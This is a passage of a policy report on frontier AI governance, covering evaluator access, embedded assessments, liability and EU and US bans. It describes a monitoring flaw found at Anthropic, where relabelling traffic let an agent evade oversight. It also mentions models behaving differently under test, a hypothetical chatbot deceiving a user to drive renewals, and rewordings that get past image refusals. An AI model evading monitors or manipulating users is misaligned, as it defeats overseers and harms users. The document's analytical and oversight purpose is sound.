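The drawback is that the developer sets the terms. The UK institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Many other governments lack legal powers too. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places that host no frontier developer. Outside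 the EU, it found no binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, and almost every evaluation body in the sample lacked the power to act on its findings.

### How much third-party evaluators see

An evaluator with "black-box" access can only send the model questions and read its answers. "Grey-box" access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. "White-box" access lets the evaluator examine the whole model and train it further. The level of access can change the result of an evaluation, because an evaluator who cannot remove a model's safeguards may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

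In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators often had only black-box access and days rather than weeks to work. The EU Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without explaining what that means. The paper suggests that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capabilities might call for white-box access.

An auditor with complete access to a model would still learn little about how its developer uses it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists board minutes, approval emails and casual conversations with employees among the things an auditor might need. Some evaluators have begun to get this kind of access through embedded assessments, in which they usually work inside the company with permissions similar to an employee's.

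*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label and let it escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a test through an ordinary interface would probably have missed it.

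The second assessment was more constrained. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI that summer investigating an attack by the company's agents on another firm. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

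The chief executives of both companies have since promised to host embedded evaluators, and the AI Office is seeking expert advice on the method, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. But evaluators have no right to enter. Even under the Code, the AI Office enforces the duty to use outside evaluators, so an evaluator given too little time can only say so in its report or turn down the work.

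### Researchers and the lesson of the Digital Services Act

Academic researchers are in an even weaker position. The frontier AI laws described here give them no right to more access to a model than an ordinary customer has, and a researcher who provokes dangerous behaviour in a model may breach the developer's terms of service. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended safe harbours, which would legally protect third-party evaluators who test in good faith. SB 53 does not include this protection.

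Researchers who study social media in Europe have a right of access to platform data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must also assess the risks of their own services. Qualifying researchers ask the platform directly for data that any visitor could see, such as public posts. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The coordinator in the country where the platform has its European base, often Ireland, makes the final decision.

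The coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is free of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The project must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or the platform's efforts to reduce one. The coordinator has 80 working days to decide. If it approves the project, it sends the platform a formal request, and the platform has 15 days to ask for changes. The platform can ask for changes only if it does not have the data, or if access would create significant weaknesses in security or in the protection of confidential information, including trade secrets. It must also propose an alternative, and the coordinator rules on the proposal within another 15 days.

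The detailed rules for internal data took effect only in October 2025, so most of the evidence concerns public data. Several platforms had become less open before then. Twitter, now X, ended free access to its data interface in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts, in 2024. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok used burdensome procedures that often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. TikTok replied that the demand for openness conflicted with EU privacy law.

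On 5 December 2025, two years after opening the case, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. It found that X's terms forbade eligible researchers to collect public data themselves and that X's application process created unnecessary barriers. The fine also covered X's misleading verification badges and inadequate advertising archive. X closed the Commission's advertising account, and the US government later barred former EU commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners from entering the country over what it called censorship of American platforms. X challenged the decision in the EU's General Court in February 2026.

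Researchers have sometimes gone to court to enforce the duty themselves. In February 2025, a Berlin court ordered X to give the non-profit Democracy Reporting International access to public data before the German election, an order X contested. A court can act within weeks on a matter that would take a regulator years.

The DSA's record suggests that if legislators create a similar right for AI researchers, a regulator should decide who qualifies, because platforms obstructed access where they ran the application process themselves. The procedure would also have to be faster, since eighty working days is about four months, long enough for a developer to replace the model a researcher has asked to study. AI researchers would often need to experiment on a model as well as read data about it, so their work would need tighter security than most studies of public posts.

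### Complaints, explanations and whistleblowers

People affected by AI in the EU have several ways to seek a remedy, but few let them seek one from the developer of a frontier model.

| Route | Who can use it | Whose conduct it concerns | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint under AI Act Article 85 | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach | Mainly companies that provide or use AI systems | An authority takes the complaint into account |
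| Complaint under Article 89(2) | Companies that build products on another company's model | The model's developer | The Commission examines the complaint |
| Explanation under Article 86 | People significantly affected by certain high-risk AI decisions | The organisation that made the decision | An explanation of the AI's role |
| AI Office whistleblower tool | People with a professional link to the company | Model developers and some system providers | A confidential channel, anonymous if they wish |
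| Product liability claim | Injured people | The product's manufacturer | Compensation |

Article 85 of the AI Act creates a broad but weak right to complain. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, the body that checks products on sale. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to compensation. The AI Office's own form excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties, according to the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. A member of the public who thinks a developer skipped its safety tests therefore cannot use the form to report it.

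Companies that have built an AI system on someone else's model can complain about the model's provider through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). They may hesitate to use it, however. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that complainants must give their names and that the company they accuse can gain access to the file. A start-up may also be unable to replace the supplier it reports.

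Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, people have a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system, but only for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A bank that refused someone a loan might have to explain the system's role, but the developer of the underlying model would not. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, calls the right essential for redress, because people cannot easily challenge a decision they do not understand. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the EU has postponed the rules for classifying them until December 2027, so the right will probably have little practical effect before then.

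Whistleblowers can reveal problems that an outsider would not know to ask about. According to *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026), employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use the AI Office's channel, which opened in November 2025. EU protection against retaliation has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. SB 53 goes further in requiring large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. But it protects only employees whose work concerns critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem might not be protected.

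### One patient's claim

Suppose when the agent disabled the hospitals' computers, doctors at one hospital could not open a patient's brain scans. Treatment for a stroke came hours late, and the patient suffered permanent damage. In the EU, the patient's best route to compensation would probably be the revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products even if they took care, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers only products that reach the market after that date, so assume the developer released its agent in 2027.

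The patient must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. The damage is the easiest to prove, since medical records can establish it. The directive also covers recognised psychological injury, damage to private property, and the destruction of data that the owner did not use for work. Companies cannot claim under the directive, so the hospitals would need another legal basis to recover their own losses.

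A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product might change as it learns after release. An agent that disables a hospital's computers while doing unrelated work would probably fail this test, but a patient may know only that the computers stopped working.

Once the patient presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. This might include the agent's activity logs, earlier tests for similar behaviour and internal reports on the incident. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets by limiting who sees a document. The court can also require the developer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which would help if the logs ran to millions of lines.

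If the developer does not comply with the order, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the patient shows that the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or that it breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the type of damage the patient suffered. Lawyers may dispute whether Article 55 of the AI Act is such a requirement. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if such defects typically cause injuries of that kind.

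Another presumption may help more with AI. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and does not have to explain how the model works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions with evidence.

Poor backups at the hospital would not reduce what the developer owes the patient. If another company had built the agent using the developer's model, the patient could sue that company, and also the developer if the model itself was defective. The developer may escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The test depends on what anyone could have known, so each published evaluation or incident report makes the defence harder to use.

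The hospitals would have less help, as would a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejected. The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have supported fault-based claims, including those by companies and victims of discrimination. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. These claimants must now rely mainly on existing national law.

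American claimants depend largely on state law, though a public authority may also sue, as California has sued OpenAI. Negligence law can require more than an industry's usual practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care by not equipping it with a working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly lacked one. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lacked it too.

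### Secrets, security and cost

Developers have good reason to worry about trade secrets. An evaluator inside the company may overhear conversations or learn how engineers solve problems, and could later work for a competitor. In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues recommend company-managed devices, physical separation from unrelated work, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a competitor. In the United States, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. With similar limits, an evaluator might pose less risk than an employee who can move directly to a competitor.

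Security is harder to judge. Remote evaluators need login credentials that thieves could steal, so work on the developer's premises can be safer. The same paper recommends logging evaluators' activity to detect misuse, but the Commission may order a developer to switch such logging off, though only as far as the evaluation requires. If someone stole the weights during those tests, the developer might have no record of how it happened. The Commission could reduce this risk by keeping its own logs where the developer cannot read them.

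Assessments also take staff time, and qualified evaluators are scarce, so embedded work may displace other testing. Charnock and colleagues argue that shared contract templates would reduce the burden and that finding flaws early would save money. This is plausible, but two short assessments are not enough to measure the savings.

Giving access also creates a legal risk. A US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI evaluator's findings could end up in court too. While access is voluntary, only companies that accept scrutiny take on this risk, which is a strong argument for making access a legal duty. The paper also suggests that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the evaluator publishes. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would also let the company suppress the findings that the public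 most needs to see.

### When compensation comes too late

Compensation cannot undo a catastrophe, and the company may not be able to pay it. The prospect of paying can make a company careful beforehand, but only up to the value of what it can lose. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $500 billion in damage, and its developer has $50 billion in assets. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A company that considered only its own losses would reject a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent expected damage of five times its cost.

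Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, because an insurer would have its own reasons to inspect the developer and charge more for poor safeguards. Nuclear power provides a partial model. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American liability for nuclear accidents at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The cap helps victims get paid quickly, but the scheme does not cover losses above it. Where losses could be that large, access matters more than redress, because an evaluator can find a dangerous flaw while the developer still has time to fix it.

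## Outright bans on uses, capabilities and development

An outright ban forbids conduct however careful or well insured the company is, whereas inspection and compensation leave a company free to sell a dangerous system if it accepts the consequences. The best-known bans in force, in Article 5 of the EU AI Act, mostly concern particular uses of AI. Campaigners and some legislators now want to ban capabilities too, or to stop companies from developing the most powerful systems.

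### The eight practices in Article 5

As enacted in 2024, Article 5 banned eight practices. Seven of the bans cover selling the system, putting it into service and using it. The eighth, on live biometric identification, covers only its use by or for the police.

| Practice | What makes it unlawful | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Hidden, manipulative or deceptive techniques distort a decision and cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to | Ordinary persuasion is lawful |
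| Exploiting vulnerability | The system exploits a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, with similar distortion and harm | Other weaknesses do not count |
| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality leads to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting | Lawful assessments for a specific purpose, such as credit checks |
| Predicting individual crime | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on facts linked to a crime |
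| Scraping faces | Untargeted collection of images from the internet or CCTV builds a facial recognition database | Targeted collection |
| Reading emotions at work or school | The system infers emotions from biometric data | Medical and safety purposes |
| Biometric categorisation | The system deduces race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality from a person's body | Labelling lawfully acquired data |
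| Live biometric identification in public | Police use it for law enforcement | Certain missing people and victims, imminent threats, and suspects in listed serious crimes, usually with prior authorisation |

These bans are much narrower than their names suggest. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act, shows that an "emotion recognition system" must work from biometric data, such as a face or voice. Article 5 therefore bars a call centre from using AI to detect anger in its employees' voices, but not from using it to infer their mood from their emails.

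The Act also excludes military and national security uses, systems made solely for scientific research, and most testing before a product reaches the market. A company could build a highly manipulative chatbot in its laboratory without breaching Article 5, as long as it did not sell or use the chatbot. The bans apply to open-source developers, although the Act exempts them from some other obligations.

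The European Commission published guidelines on Article 5 on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. The guidelines, about 140 pages long, explain each element of each ban and give examples of what it does and does not cover. They do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively. The Commission also expects developers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses, where feasible and proportionate. A ban on a use can therefore lead to something like a duty for the developer, even when a customer would be the one misusing the system.

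The Commission must consider each year whether the list of banned practices needs to change, but to change it, the Commission has to propose a law to the European Parliament and the member states' governments. They added a ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes this way in July 2026. By contrast, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold for general-purpose models through a delegated act, a faster procedure in which Parliament and the governments can object but do not have to draft a new law.

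The maximum fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though for small companies it is whichever is lower. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.4 billion, more than twice the maximum fine for skipping its safety evaluations.

### What an enforcer must prove about manipulation

The ban on harmful manipulation is probably the most relevant of the eight to general-purpose chatbots. Suppose a company trains a companion chatbot to maximise subscription renewals. The chatbot falsely tells a lonely user that it will suffer and disappear unless the user buys the most expensive plan. Over six months, the user spends rent money on the plan.

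An authority could easily show that the company supplied the chatbot in the EU, and the chat logs would contain the false statement. The Act refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", so the company might answer that nobody instructed the chatbot to lie. However, the Commission's guidelines explain that a system can learn manipulation from its training data, or from a training process that rewards it for pleasing people, and that the ban can apply even if the provider did not intend this.

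Next, the authority must show that the technique had the aim or the effect of materially distorting behaviour, which means appreciably impairing the user's ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. An internal memo about frightening users into renewing would be good evidence of the aim. The effect is harder to prove, because nobody can observe what the user would have done without the lie.

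Data from many users would help. If the company had shown the plea to a random half of its users, and 9% of them bought the plan compared with 4% of the others, then about five of every nine buyers in the first group bought it because of the plea. The authority could not tell from these figures which buyers those were, but the Act covers the distortion of a group's behaviour as well as an individual's, so the authority could argue that it does not need to identify them. It would still have to get the results from the company.

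Finally, the authority must connect the distorted decision to significant harm, which can be physical, psychological or financial. Losing the rent money would probably qualify, but a single unwanted monthly payment is probably too small. The authority does not have to prove that the company meant to hurt anyone, and it can act before the harm occurs if harm is reasonably likely.

The company could dispute nearly every one of these steps. A case might be easier under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which uses very similar language about distorted decisions but does not require significant harm. A consumer authority that only wanted to stop the false plea might prefer the directive.

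### The enforcement record since February 2025

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but the provisions on fines took effect only on 2 August 2025. Member states had to name their enforcement authorities by the same date, and many did not. No authority had publicly announced a fine under Article 5 by the end of 2025.

The absence of public fines is weak evidence about how well the bans work. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and governments must report their fines to the Commission once a year. But it is hard to count any companies that withdrew a product after a warning, since they may have left no public record, or any that never launched a product because the article forbids it.

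Regulators have brought more visible cases under older laws. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority used the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, to fine Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of faces scraped from the internet. Article 5 of the EU AI Act now explicitly bans this practice. Clearview, an American company with no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable. A more specific ban would not by itself solve the problem of collecting a fine from a company with no assets in Europe.

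In March 2025, Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people at banned gatherings, which could include Budapest's Pride march. Civil-society groups and members of the European Parliament argued that this breached the ban on live identification, whose exceptions do not cover minor offences. Part of the dispute is whether the system counts as live. The definition in Osborne Clarke's text includes "limited short delays" to prevent circumvention, but sets no time limit. The case also shows a weakness of leaving enforcement to national authorities, who may have to act against their own country's police.

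### What twenty jurisdictions forbid

Article 5 is unusual in being binding, detailed and backed by large fines. The August 2026 mapping by Schwab and colleagues allows a comparison with bans elsewhere. It covers the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Brazil, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and government websites for rules relevant to general-purpose AI. They accepted only primary texts, including non-binding guidance and bills that had not passed, and collected 101 instruments. AI tools helped extract the provisions, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers recorded a rule as absent only after completing a standard search for it.

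Of the 127 prohibitions found, 90 address a use of AI, 24 address a capability, and 13 are outcome bans, which forbid a harmful result regardless of what the system was designed to do. About half of the use bans are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for most of the capability bans, and many of these appear in ethics principles or guidance that no court would enforce.

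The total probably overstates how much these places forbid. Schwab and colleagues note that provisions in Japan and Taiwan mostly prescribe steps to reduce a harm, and a company complies by taking those steps even if the harm still happens. Those provisions are closer to duties than to bans. In Australia, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates, the wording is often only that someone "should" avoid something.

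Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% specify no method for detecting a breach. Among those that do, more than half rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14%, or roughly eight prohibitions, identify an outside monitor. Absolute bans, which have no exceptions or conditions, are less likely to specify a method, and 27 of the 39 include none. Conditional bans specify one more often because they usually belong to regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

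When a ban doesn't specify how violations will be detected, the omission matters more if the ban covers a capability than if it covers, for example, sexual images of children, which ordinary police already investigate. Police catch thieves even though theft laws don't specify a means of detection, but a theft usually has a victim who notices it. A dangerous capability inside a company's model may have no victim until someone uses it.

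No prohibition in the sample defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Few jurisdictions could enforce such a threshold through their evaluators. Eleven have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU has given that body the power to act on its findings.

Prohibitions are also rarest where the potential harm is greatest. The researchers found one prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none on offensive hacking capabilities. They excluded defence and national security law, which might contain others. Prohibitions are more common in areas such as child protection and manipulation, where legislators could add them to criminal law or online safety law.

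These figures cover what the texts contain, not how they are enforced. The researchers counted each section of an instrument once, so a short statutory ban has the same weight as a paragraph of advice. They chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately, so the results do not represent the world. Their categories draw partly on the EU AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than other categories might. Still, the gap between 90 use bans and 24 capability bans is too large for small coding errors to explain.

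### From use bans to red lines

The preference for use bans means that an authority usually has to wait for a forbidden use or result before it can intervene, whereas an evaluator can test for a capability before release. Article 5 partly avoids this delay by forbidding the sale of some systems as well as their use. A sales ban works when a product has an obvious forbidden purpose, such as software that reads office workers' emotions, but it works poorly for a general-purpose model, whose developer sells the same system to vaccine researchers and people planning a poisoning.

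The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international prohibitions that outsiders could verify. The Future Society, the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley lead the campaign. Their workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of human control over AI, help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons.

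The campaign's proposals cover some uses but focus mainly on capabilities. Independent evaluators would test models before deployment, and an international body would audit compliance. Developers would therefore have to show that a model lacked a forbidden capability. According to Schwab and colleagues, none of the twenty jurisdictions has prohibitions that work this way, so negotiators would have little national law to copy. Jurisdictions can also treat the same risk quite differently. To prevent loss of control, guidance in New South Wales calls for limits on self-replication and a working kill switch, while India's calls for human approval of critical actions.

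American support for a red line looks unlikely for now. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Most frontier developers are American, so a red line that the United States rejected would leave out the companies most important to cover.

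### Would the superintelligence ban already catch today's models?

The day after that speech, Sanders and Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. They want to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill has not become law. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a British bill has a similar aim.

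The bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms human cognition in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The introduced text is slightly narrower than the sponsors' earlier summary, which also covered systems that only matched humans.

A separate, much broader clause bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". The bill, as quoted by Reason, defines this as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include deceiving humans, modifying its own functions and helping to design weapons of mass destruction.

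It is debatable whether any existing model already meets the main definition. The best models outperform nearly everyone at many mathematical and programming tasks, but whether that is enough depends on how one divides human thought into domains and whether one compares the models with an average adult, a leading specialist or a team of specialists. A prosecutor and a developer could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same test scores.

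The precursor clause probably covers current models. The sponsors said in September that these models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is another of the six traits, and can "automate research to build smarter AI". In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. A developer could reply that to "automate" research means to do all of it without people, and that doubling the pace is not a great acceleration. But a model needs only one of the traits to be covered, and it would be hard to argue that a fluent chatbot has no capacity to deceive anyone.

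Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and it would not pause small or specialised ones that have none of the listed traits. For frontier models, the clause would in effect ban products already in use. It also forbids people to possess or fund such a system, so on its face it could apply to an investor, or to a hobbyist who had downloaded a capable open model. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and Reason notes that reckless violations would count as well as intentional ones.

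The bill would have a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of experts, draw these lines. Companies would submit plans to the department before developing a model and would need its approval before public deployment. Until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules, the bill would halt work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as the EU's.

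In a criminal case, however, a judge and jury would make the final decision on whether a trait "could lead to" a kind of machine that may not exist yet. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning, and a defendant would almost certainly ask them to do so. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. That bill might attract Republicans, but it would need to define the term, which the current bill uses once without defining.

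### The case for banning a capability

Supporters of capability bans can accept most of these drafting criticisms and still want a ban. One reason is that a ban makes it clear in advance that a product will never be lawful. Investors then have no reason to fund it, whereas under a duty to test, the product might still pass. An engineer asked to build it can also point to the ban as a simple reason to refuse.

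The bill's greatest weakness is its definition, and the signal it sends can only be as clear as that definition. A better draft could name specific tests and scores, or a compute level, and let an agency update them. This would tell companies what was banned, but it would also introduce errors. A compute limit would stop some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones, and developers could train a model to score just below a limit on a test. Definitions also go out of date. A legislature could reasonably accept some errors to prevent a catastrophe, but imprisoning someone for crossing an imprecise limit would be harder to justify.

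Another argument for flat bans is that they limit companies' political influence by giving the regulator less to negotiate. An agency that decides whether each company's safeguards are adequate will spend years negotiating with those companies, and may come to share their outlook. Casar, quoted in Roll Call, objects to letting companies rely on their own tolerance for risk, which he says "is not how this works in any other industry".

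The Sanders-Casar bill would not remove that discretion, since its department would grant charters and approve deployments. Even without those powers, someone would have to decide which models counted as superintelligent, and companies would lobby over that decision instead. But an agency can settle a definition once and in public, which makes favouritism easier to see than in dozens of confidential reviews. The argument is therefore strongest for a narrow ban with a published test, and weak for one that relies on phrases like "could lead to".

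The most serious argument is that some harms cannot be undone. Sanders has compared the danger to Chernobyl and to a global pandemic. Suppose that development has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with cost L, and that a ban would remove a fraction e of that risk while giving up benefits worth B. On expected value alone, the ban is worth having if

e × p × L > B.

If the chance of a catastrophe were 1% and the loss from it were $100 trillion, a ban that removed half the risk would justify giving up as much as $500 billion in benefits. If development moved abroad and the ban removed only a twentieth of the risk, the figure would fall to $50 billion. Nobody knows the real values. Supporters of a ban can add that no sum of money represents human extinction, so the loss should be valued far higher.

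Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, supports an AI agency and is open to a temporary pause, perhaps for years, but opposes a "permanent, unilateral ban". In the formula, a permanent ban makes B larger because it gives up the benefits even after researchers have learned to build such systems safely, and a unilateral ban makes e smaller. The sponsors respond to the concern about acting unilaterally that the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. Those measures might raise e, but the ban would apply at home whether or not they succeeded. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, also praised the sponsors but did not endorse the bill, asking for a "more measured approach".

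A ban also reduces risk only if someone can detect violations, which is difficult when a company keeps a model for internal use or when the model behaves differently under test. Supporters can reply that training a frontier model requires many specialised chips, a lot of electricity and many employees, any of whom might report a violation. The Sanders-Casar agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their development. Schwab and colleagues describe early work on hardware and cryptographic methods that could verify how much computing a company had used without revealing the model. These methods could show that a large training run took place, but not what the resulting model could do.

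Another option is to ban something easier to observe. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would impose a moratorium on building new AI data centres. An inspector could check compliance by visiting a construction site, without evaluating a model. But the ban would also block data centres intended for harmless AI services, and companies could still train more capable models in their existing data centres.

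## Bans that depend on a condition

An outright ban leaves a company no lawful way to continue the forbidden activity. Many bans in AI law apply only if a company has failed to do something, such as install safeguards or obtain a licence. The company can continue if it meets that condition, so the ban contains a duty. In practice, the ban's strictness depends heavily on who has to prove whether the company met the condition.

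### The EU ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers AI systems that produce realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, with an exception for people whom national law allows to handle it, such as police investigators. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

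The Commission had not proposed either ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* traces them to the negotiating position that the member states' governments adopted in March 2026. The law firm Paul Weiss notes that the Commission and authorities in the UK and Ireland had already opened formal investigations into AI-generated sexualised images.

A company that sells or supplies a system breaches the bans if the system's intended purpose is to produce the forbidden material. It also breaches them if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and ...". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that the company observes or others report. An organisation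 that only uses a system breaches the bans only if it does so in order to make the material.

If an app offers to undress people in photographs, an authority could use screenshots of its website to prove that this is its intended purpose, because the AI Act, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, defines intended purpose by the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A filter that blocked pictures of celebrities would not make the app lawful. An app for consenting adults could be lawful, but the regulation's preamble expects it to have a reliable way of collecting and demonstrating consent. The ban on child abuse material applies regardless of consent.

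A general image model is harder to judge. Suppose a chatbot's image editor refuses plain requests to undress a colleague, but users find a rewording that works about one time in five. The result is reproducible and requires no technical modification, so the editor's legality depends on its safeguards. The preamble suggests several, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and images, and acting on reports of abuse. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. A company would have a good defence if it fixed the flaw within two days of the first report, but probably not if it ignored reports for three months.

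The preamble also states that companies may develop models technically capable of generating such images, but must test, filter, monitor and repair the systems they sell. The legislators answer the objection that the bans restrict free expression by describing them as "limited to requiring providers to implement 'reasonable and adequate' measures" in systems not intended for the material. For general image models, the ban therefore works as a duty of care, though a breach carries the high fines that the AI Act reserves for prohibited practices.

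This approach is harder to apply to open models. A developer cannot monitor a model that people run on their own computers, and the preamble allows for this in its standard for reasonable corrections. The preamble does not explain whether removing a safety filter counts as significant technical modification. A court might well decide that it doesn't count if a user can remove the filter by deleting one line of code.

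The same regulation postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The legislators' main reasons were that technical standards and guidance were late, so companies did not know precisely what would count as compliance, and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

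For the bans, by contrast, the legislators set a start date only about four months after publication, even though no technical standard defines "reasonable and adequate" safeguards for image models either. The high-risk duties probably start later because companies must prepare evidence before they sell a system, and some products also need approval from an outside assessment body. A company can sell an image model without anyone's approval, and an authority can object later. A duty that worked in the same way could have started equally early, so bans may not be inherently quicker to introduce than duties.

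### The release ban that California and New York dropped

California's SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act took a similar approach to catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. A developer could have released a model without permission, but it would have broken the law if it misjudged the risk badly enough.

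Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. He warned that the bill could therefore give the public "a false sense of security".

The New York legislature passed its version in June 2025. The bill defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Harm caused by a criminal using the model counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the crime was a foreseeable result, and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to the amendment that removed its release ban.

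The laws that followed in both states contain no release ban, although neither governor argued that companies should be free to release models they know are too dangerous.

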